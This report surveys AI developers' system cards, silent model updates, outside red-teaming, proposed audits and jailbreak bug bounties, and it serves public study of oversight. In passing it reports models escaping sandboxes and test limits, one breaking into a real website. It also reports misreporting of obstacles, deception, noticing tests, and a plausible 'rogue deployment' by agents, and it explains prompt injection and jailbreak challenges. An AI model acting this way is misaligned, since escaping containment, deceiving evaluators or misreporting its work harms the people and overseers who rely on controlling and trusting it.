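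A system card's length is a poor guide to its quality. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, about 50% more than its successor in September, but the shorter card does not mean the company had become less open. Much of a long card repeats the previous one with new numbers. Mowshowitz skips those parts, but less experienced readers may not know which parts to skip.

### What 100 model cards contained

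Smaller developers tend to write much less about safety in their cards. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They looked for 11 categories of information and marked each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. Only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses. About 20% dealt with interpretability, or how to understand the model's inner workings. Mamirov and colleagues write that several critical categories fell below half, but interpretability is the only one below half in the figures they give. The more serious problem is that many entries were shallow, since a card could count as covering safety by mentioning it in a sentence.

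The cards were also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across the cards and the five frontier developers' documents they also reviewed. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, and even licence information appeared under eight. Mitchell's paper had offered a common template, but after seven years of voluntary adoption, developers evidently still didn't share one.

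In a second exercise, software searched for public documents about 50 models. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, how fully the documents covered each topic. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of the total score. Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored about 80%, while smaller developers mostly scored between 40% and 65%. Information about deceptive behaviour was the scarcest, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points on it. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 on child safety.

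These scores measure whether information is public anywhere, so a blog post can make up for a gap in a card. They also don't reflect when the information was published. xAI scored near the top a few months after launching its flagship model without a card.

### Four lapses in 2025

Between February and July 2025, three developers launched four prominent systems without a card.

| System | Launch | Card | Delay |
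|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

OpenAI first released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It published the system card 23 days later, and wrote in it that safety testing had been completed before the launch. If so, only publication was delayed, but subscribers went those 23 days without a card describing the tests.

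Google made much the same defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it had still not appeared. Google also argued that the release was experimental, although anyone could use the model. The British government's institute had tested earlier Gemini models, but Google did not answer questions about whether British or American government evaluators had tested this one. By then Google had promised this kind of reporting three times: at the White House, under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and in Seoul. It eventually published a six-page card.

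An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get its own system card because it was not a frontier model. This reasoning has some merit. The White House pledge that OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the state of the art at the time, and two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a card. In May 2025 it also published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page. But developers decide which of their own models count as frontier models, and programmers were building products on GPT-4.1 from the day it came out.

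xAI said least. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the launch of Grok 4, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He did not give the results. xAI published them in its card six weeks after the launch.

The complaints about Grok 4 are better evidence of a norm than the complaints about Gemini. Google's critics could point to a specific promise to publish reports on new models. xAI had never signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which included openness about risk assessment but set no deadline for a system card. Its critics mostly objected that it had not done what other frontier developers did. They also worked for xAI's rivals, which may have influenced their criticism.

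It is less clear why so many lapses came within six months. Nolan and Kahn suggest that competition had increased and that the new American administration cared less about safety promises. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for the same companies publishing cards for other models in the same months.

All three developers resumed publishing cards. OpenAI issued one with GPT-5 in August 2025 and has done so for its main models since, though its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version. xAI published cards for Grok 4.1 and later models, and Google published one for Gemini 3 in November 2025. Meta had not skipped a card, but critics had said its Llama 4 report lacked detail. It has since documented its Muse models. Some of this return may be due more to law than to criticism. The European Union's requirements for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August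 2025, before the GPT-5 and Grok 4 cards were published, and California has required transparency reports from large developers since January 2026.

### Did an old card cover the new Deep Think?

Google soon faced another complaint, this time about which model a card described. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems, but published no new card. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

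The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google why. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher relays the group's account of two replies. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

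A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model since the update, and that Google had spent that week pointing people to an evaluation of the model's predecessor.

The inference is reasonable but not certain. Extra thinking time can raise a model's score substantially, so the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% does not by itself show that Google had changed the underlying model. The timing of the next release suggests a change more strongly. Google's second reply also matters. If the company did run new evaluations, it may have complied with the wording of its framework, which, as Gallagher quotes it, requires testing but does not mention publication. Even then, the public may have had access to a different model from the one the card described.

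### Matching a card to the model in use

Outsiders could not settle the Deep Think dispute because they could not tell which model was behind the product. They have the same problem with every major developer. Abraham and Bucknall studied what they call silent updates, in which a company changes a model, its filters or its hidden instructions without saying so. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

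Their Silent Updates Scorecard rates these companies out of 37 points, using 29 questions on matters such as version names, change logs and the retirement of old models. One researcher scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and another checked whether the evidence supported each score. The average was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta's API was closed to many users for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could inspect.

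Abraham and Bucknall argue that a card applies to the model a customer is using only if the card names the exact version the company tested, that version is still available, and the card describes the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. They call this a chain of custody, a term police use for tracking evidence, and they did not find a complete one at any of the nine companies.

System cards usually named a model without identifying the exact version tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the safety scores. An undated name can refer to many versions, as when DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request, but some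 of its danger scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, so not all of them described the released model.

Naming the version would still not be enough. When a customer's software requests a particular version, the API returns the name of the model that answered, but the company supplies that name, and none of the nine companies gave customers a way to check it. Chatbot users had even less information, because none of the seven companies that ran a chatbot told them which dated version they were talking to. This is roughly the information that the Midas Project wanted from Google.

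Seven of the nine companies published safety scores, so the missing link does not mean that they skip testing. Abraham and Bucknall argue that it reflects a choice, since parts of the solution already exist. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file is altered. An evaluator can record the hash and check for it later. This is an improvement, though the evaluator still has to trust that Replicate is running the file it claims to run. A hash of the model also would not reflect changes to filters outside the model. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not.

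Independent testing could close part of the gap, because testers can repeat a card's evaluations and look for large differences in the results, even without a hash. But six of the nine companies' terms of service forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in a way that could cover it. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that different changes should trigger different duties. A jump in dangerous ability would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a filter or hidden instruction would require an entry in a public log. They admit that their numerical thresholds are only illustrative and that companies might learn to keep their models' behaviour steady on the prompts the monitors use.

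### Self-description and checkable facts

Critics have good reason to call a system card selective self-description. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them, decides what counts as a worrying result and writes the summary. Mowshowitz, who is more patient with these documents than most, complains that Anthropic's risk judgments come down to "vibes". Scores rise with each model, and the company decides whether they have risen enough to cross a threshold without having specified in advance what score would cross it. He thinks Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, and cites METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such research at the company by a factor of about 1.9.

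Defenders can reply that system cards disclose facts companies had little commercial reason to volunteer. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and that during outside testing it had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its November card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work and had at first resisted jailbreaks less well (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

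Some admissions in system cards can also help sell the model. A company that reports a "Critical" level of hacking ability warns the public, but it also tells customers that the model is extremely good with computers. Admitting that a model is less honest or harder to monitor has no such benefit, so findings of that kind are better evidence of candour, though they don't show that the company reported everything it found.

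Critics have also used cards as evidence against the companies that wrote them. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that it was activating the safeguards its framework called for. Gallagher points out that on page 29 OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but two outside readers, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not.

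The objection therefore seems right about a card's verdicts but only partly right about its facts. A verdict such as "low risk" is the company's opinion. Another laboratory can try to reproduce a score on a public test, at least roughly, if the terms of service allow it. Outsiders can't reproduce results from employees' private use, so readers can only decide how far to trust the company. Findings by named outsiders are easier to check than either kind of result, because the outsider can publish its own version. In April, a day after releasing the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of tests by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report.

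## External red-teaming before release

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. The developer chooses the testers, drafts the contract, and decides which version of the model they test and when testing ends. The leading American developers have nevertheless made outside testing a routine part of their major launches. But the arrangements vary so much that a reader learns little just from knowing that outsiders tested a model.

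### Four kinds of tester

Developers recruit some testers as individuals, such as virologists, lawyers or speakers of a particular language, to try the model on subjects they know. OpenAI keeps a pool of these experts, the Red Teaming Network. In *Early access for safety testing*, in December 2024, it also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models.

Specialist evaluators bring their own tests. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests knowledge of biology, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Since they run similar tests on several developers' models, their results allow comparisons between developers that a company's own scores usually don't.

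Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private testers mostly lack. The British and American institutes have done most of the government testing. Public red-teaming events are open to almost anyone, but they usually cover only models that have already been released.

OpenAI uses "red-teaming" more narrowly than most people do, to mean attempts to break particular safeguards. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three other forms of external assessment. In independent evaluations, outside groups apply their own methods to a question such as whether the model schemes against its users. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks and report in surveys how much the model helped. In methodology reviews, outsiders check the company's own experiments without repeating them.

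OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve, and few outsiders have the computing power to do the same. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

### The steps of a test

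According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, a red-teaming campaign starts with deciding what to test, who should test it, which models testers may use and what form their reports should take. OpenAI's testers then sign non-disclosure agreements, excerpts of which the company has published. The published terms let testers use their results in research only if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval before publication.

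The contract defines "confidential" to include anything testers discover by using a model, or a snapshot of one, that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Results from the launched version therefore become easier to publish on launch day. But outsiders often test earlier snapshots, which the company may never release, and on a plain reading those results stay confidential. Under one excerpt of the contract, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract's terms are also confidential, so testers who think them unfair can't easily complain in public.

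OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and model usage from the companies.

Companies differ in how much access they give outside testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies about this for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Meta had given at least one outside tester a "helpful-only" model without safeguards. OpenAI also let testers read the model's written reasoning when they needed to. Google had switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. All three limited how many queries testers could send, but set the limits higher than for ordinary customers. None reported letting testers retrain the model or inspect its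 internal workings.

After testing, outsiders report their findings to the company, which usually publishes a summary in the system card. OpenAI asks the tester to check its summary for factual errors but has the final say over the card, as Google does over its own. Some findings are never published. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, as government institutes do with some of their tests.

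Testers can also publish separately if the company approves. METR has done so, and stated after one such review that it had not changed its conclusions or tone at OpenAI's request. That is reassuring about METR, but readers depend on testers to volunteer this information, and a less well-known group that needs the next contract might soften its wording at a company's request without disclosing it.

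A bad result delays a release only if the developer decides it should. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early snapshot, even internally, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version that did better in Anthropic's own tests. Apollo's warning probably helped, but Anthropic itself judged when the problem was small enough to release the model.

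External tests can also finish too late to inform some decisions about deploying a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use within the company, so their findings could still have delayed the public launch but not the internal one.

### From GPT-4 to the government institutes

The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023, introducing the same kind of test at two rival companies within months. The team, which later became METR, could not retrain the early versions of GPT-4 that it had, and it found them ineffective at copying themselves.

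Developers have taken part in most of METR's work since. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears beside a list of 15 evaluation reports published from March 2023 to September 2026. METR partnered with a developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. It could do so because anyone can download those models, but it had to wait until they were released.

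The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced it in May. Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over three days, 2,244 people tested the models in 50-minute sessions. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 challenges, which ranged from security to misinformation and human rights.

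Roughly 15% of the conversations ended with a model doing what the challenge asked. Participants were most successful at getting models to make false claims about arithmetic and geography. The organisers also observed that successful attempts were often hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so a model could mislead someone who wasn't trying to attack it.

The DEF CON exercise showed that a large and varied crowd would turn up and find faults, but it was a poor example of how to test models before release. Most of the models were already public, and participants had no time for elaborate tests and did not know whose model they were using. The organisers did not rank the companies in their main report, which came out in 2024, when some of the models were already out of date.

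Governments soon wanted earlier and deeper access. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the American institute early access to its next model, and *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* noted a similar deal with the British institute in June. On 29 August the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results in November and December.

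These agreements were voluntary, and neither institute could block a launch. They did give companies a government's opinion on whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, which private testers could not offer. They also made it slightly awkward for a company to withdraw.

The British institute, now called UK AISI, has kept its access and gained more. For GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI gave it access to prototypes of the model's safeguards, to the policy on biological content, and to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. This let the institute look for weaknesses much more efficiently than an outsider who had to guess how the safeguards worked.

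The American institute has had a harder time. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A new director lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

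The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politics could bias the findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

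A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework on early government access to models. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The US government's version of external red-teaming has therefore become mostly private, although the practice began as a way to show the public an outside opinion.

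### Months, then days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only two months in. For o3, which OpenAI released later that month, some testers had less than a week.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The reply is partly convincing, because a test that took a month to build for one model may take an afternoon to run on the next, and by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models far more often than in 2023. But automation speeds up only the tests people have already thought of, and the dangers the tester described in GPT-4 took time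 to discover.

METR's account of its o3 testing supports the complaint. METR wrote that it had tested the model for a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. An evaluator in this position may underestimate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave outside evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most such evaluations.

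External testers still had only brief access to at least one major model in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo received a first snapshot on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but this was weak evidence of good conduct because the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Designing better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in the card could easily have assumed that Apollo had approved the model.

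OpenAI did somewhat better with GPT-5.5. It told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester was more than two weeks, choosing that answer over "more than three". That is longer than a few days but still short of the European code's four weeks.

Longer access would not have solved every problem, because evaluators are also short of staff. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR decided not to evaluate the model, citing limited capacity and a broader project with the company. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may change a model substantially during four weeks of testing, in which case outsiders will have tested a different version from the one customers receive.

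METR's broader projects are not tied to a model's launch date. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, whether or not the underlying models were about to be released. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies disclosed how they used the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

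A week with a model in a chat window probably wouldn't have been enough to reach that conclusion. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October. But a regular assessment can miss a dangerous model that arrives just after it ends, so it complements testing before release and can't replace it.

### Who tests for whom

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked each of the nine companies in the 2026 index whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. Five companies answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

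| Developer | Outside testers it named | What it disclosed about money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The American and British institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | No financial ties with the two institutes or METR; free model use for all assessors as needed |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays evaluators, whatever they conclude |
| Anthropic | UK AISI, with a pointer to its system cards for more | No answer |
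| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | No answer |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable |

The survey defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company, but the answers fit that definition only loosely. OpenAI listed only the two government institutes and METR as having neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependency on it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. It does not count free model credits as a financial incentive because testers use them mainly for the tests.

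Meta has closer ties to one tester on its list, Scale AI. In 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to run Meta's AI work. Scale may well have tested Meta's model honestly, but it is hard to call Scale independent when Meta owns nearly half of it.

Apollo tested for three of the four companies that used outsiders, and Irregular and SecureBio each tested for two. This concentration helps evaluators notice when a model is unusual, because they see models from several companies. But a mistake in one group's method can affect the whole industry's results, and a handful of customers can decide whether an evaluator stays in business.

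External evaluators need money to hire skilled staff, and there is no easy way to fund them without compromising their independence. METR relies on donations, so it has no commercial incentive to please developers, but it still needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. A company that disliked a METR report could decline to invite it back.

### The case for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for AI auditors who, like professional auditors in other industries, examine private records and publish an opinion that outsiders can use. They argue that publishing more documents isn't enough to earn trust, because some details should stay secret and most of the others need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also can't tell from a published summary whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result.

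Under the proposal, auditors would examine companies as well as models, because a developer can test a model thoroughly and still let it be stolen or ignore its own safety staff. They would review security, internal use and decision-making, read governance records and interview employees. They would also check for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model and social harms such as addiction.

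Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The first level is the best current practice. The second, which gives auditors more private information and a wider view of the company, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

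Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the auditing. The paper acknowledges the idea's main weaknesses. Audits could become box-ticking, companies could shop around for a friendly auditor, and an auditor that depends on its client's fees has a reason to be lenient. The paper's proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

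METR has been cautious about taking on this role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* prioritized the science of evaluation over conducting audits, and said a larger role would depend on what governments prefer, whether companies are willing to give access and whether METR can hire successfully. A shortage of qualified people is probably the most immediate obstacle. An auditing industry that grew quickly enough to cover every frontier developer might not maintain its standards.

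### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale that describes what a developer gives a tester, not how much confidence the result deserves.

| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
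| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its word choices | Also detailed test methods and the model's settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They regard AL1 as the minimum under the European code and AL2 as within developers' reach today. The model access that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 already met much of AL1, but the time allowed for testing did not. Developers seem more willing to let outsiders test a more dangerous version of a model than to give them longer to test it, perhaps because delaying a release is worse for them.

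Deeper access mainly helps testers avoid wrongly concluding that a model is safe. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it detects that it is being tested. Testers who see only its answers can struggle to tell which. Reading the model's reasoning helps, and retraining the model or examining its internal activity can help more.

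Developers' objections are about security and staff time. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets, reveal weaknesses in the safeguards or use an unprotected model to do harm. Testers who work for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. OpenAI provides only public or production-ready models by default, and attaches strict security conditions to anything more sensitive. Staff also have to set up these controls and supervise the testers.

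Most of these risks have familiar remedies. Testers can work through an interface without access to the model's weights, use accounts that expire, or read sensitive papers in a supervised room. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Charnock and colleagues note that companies in other industries routinely show outsiders equally sensitive material.

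Deep access can also improve the developer's own security. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix them before a malicious attacker found them.

In the summer of 2026, developers gained a stronger objection to outside testing than the risk of losing trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the limits of hacking tests run by two of its outside partners. One partner, UK AISI, had connected its test to the internet and switched off the models' hacking filters to see what the models could really do. It identified 19 unauthorised events, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began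 and contained it within about an hour.

In the other case, Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI announced it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and what monitoring it expects.

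Both incidents show that testing an unprotected model is now dangerous in itself. That is a good reason to require evaluators to have secure premises, but a weaker reason to admit fewer evaluators. Neither tester leaked anything or misused its access, and OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its own development environments from a separate incident involving Hugging Face. But strict security requirements will favour governments and well-funded firms over the small nonprofits that started the practice.

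The companies have now formally agreed to some form of audit. On 29 September 2026 the White House published a voluntary accord with six signatories. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can keep the December promise by signing a contract.

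## Bug bounties for model vulnerabilities

Developers choose the red-teamers and auditors who test their models, but bug bounties, as software companies have long run them, are open to strangers. The White House commitments let companies choose which flaws to pay for. Since then, the leading American developers have paid readily for flaws in their software, but much less readily for flaws in how their models behave.

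### From report to payment

A company first publishes the bounty's scope, which lists the systems outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw that earn money. A researcher who finds such a flaw reports it, along with the steps that produced it. Staff repeat those steps and, if the flaw appears, judge its severity, pay accordingly and repair it. The researcher may at some point describe the flaw in public.

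The rules Anthropic set on 7 May 2026 for its public bounty are fairly typical. A report that staff can't reproduce earns nothing. If two people report the same flaw, only the first is paid, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one payment. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. In return, researchers must not tell anyone else about the flaw until the company gives written permission. Anthropic can also dismiss false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI, presumably because these take almost no effort to write but a lot of staff time to check.

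Payment depends on severity. xAI offers $250 to $750 for a minor flaw and $10,000 to $20,000 for a critical one. It asks researchers to support their claims with a CVSS score, the security industry's standard severity rating for software flaws.

Bug bounties produce a steady flow of repairs to ordinary software. OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 and had paid for reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

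### Why a jailbreak is an awkward bug

HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, separates AI security from AI safety in its guide *AI Bug Bounty*. A security flaw might expose a model's hidden instructions, while a safety flaw concerns what the model does or tells people. Jailbreaks mostly count as safety flaws. Each step of a software bounty is harder to carry out for safety flaws.

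The first difficulty is reproducing a reported attack. A language model's output is partly random, so the model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request on the next. A company therefore has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify for a bounty, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An attack that succeeds one time in twenty would fall short of most thresholds, but a patient attacker could repeat it until it works.

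People also disagree about severity, because the harm from an answer depends on who asked, why, and what they could have found elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. A White House report described a jailbreak of the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, which security staff make every day to find and fix flaws. On that view, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. No equivalent of a CVSS score was available for rating the jailbreak's severity, and Anthropic asked an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, for her opinion of the report.

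Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than many software flaws, which a programmer can repair by changing a few lines. A jailbreak exploits patterns the model learned throughout its training, so blocking one wording may leave many others that still work. More training might help, but it takes time and can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A filter outside the model is quicker to adjust but also blocks some harmless requests.

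OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its first bug bounty, arguing roughly that model safety issues were not individual bugs of the sort that a bounty handles well. This is a sound explanation of why a company would struggle to fix a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the company would be better off without the report.

### Who gets paid for what, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's April 2023 bug bounty paid $200 to $20,000, according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a report in The Verge. The company excluded issues related to the content of prompts and responses, including getting ChatGPT to write malicious code.

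Google extended its own bounty to AI later that year, with a slightly different scope. By July 2025 it accepted reports of prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but still excluded jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google relaunched the programme that year with a top reward for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something harmful.

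Prompt attacks and jailbreaks differ in who gets hurt. In one common kind of prompt attack, called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads them follows them against its user's interests. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they asked for, and any victim is somebody else. Bounties have mostly covered prompt attacks. Developers moved faster to protect their customers than to protect other people, as they did with their promises to cover copyright claims.

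Anthropic was the first of the three to pay for jailbreaks themselves. After running an invitation-only bounty for safety flaws, it offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. Participants tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, so any flaws they found would not be in a public product.

Anthropic published the results of its bounty, which is rare. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and had to get a model protected by new filters to answer all ten in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this and that none found a universal jailbreak.

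A larger group had more success between 3 and 10 February 2025, when anyone could attack a public demonstration of the filters. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers held over 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams earned a total of $55,000 for jailbreaks, including at least one universal jailbreak. The demonstration differed from the earlier prototype, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that had stopped after the first test would have been overconfident in its filters.

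Anthropic then raised its offer with a second bounty in May 2025, which paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the filters. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* tied this work to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company needed the filters to meet the policy's safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic therefore had a practical use for the results, which it would not have had with a general offer to buy jailbreaks.

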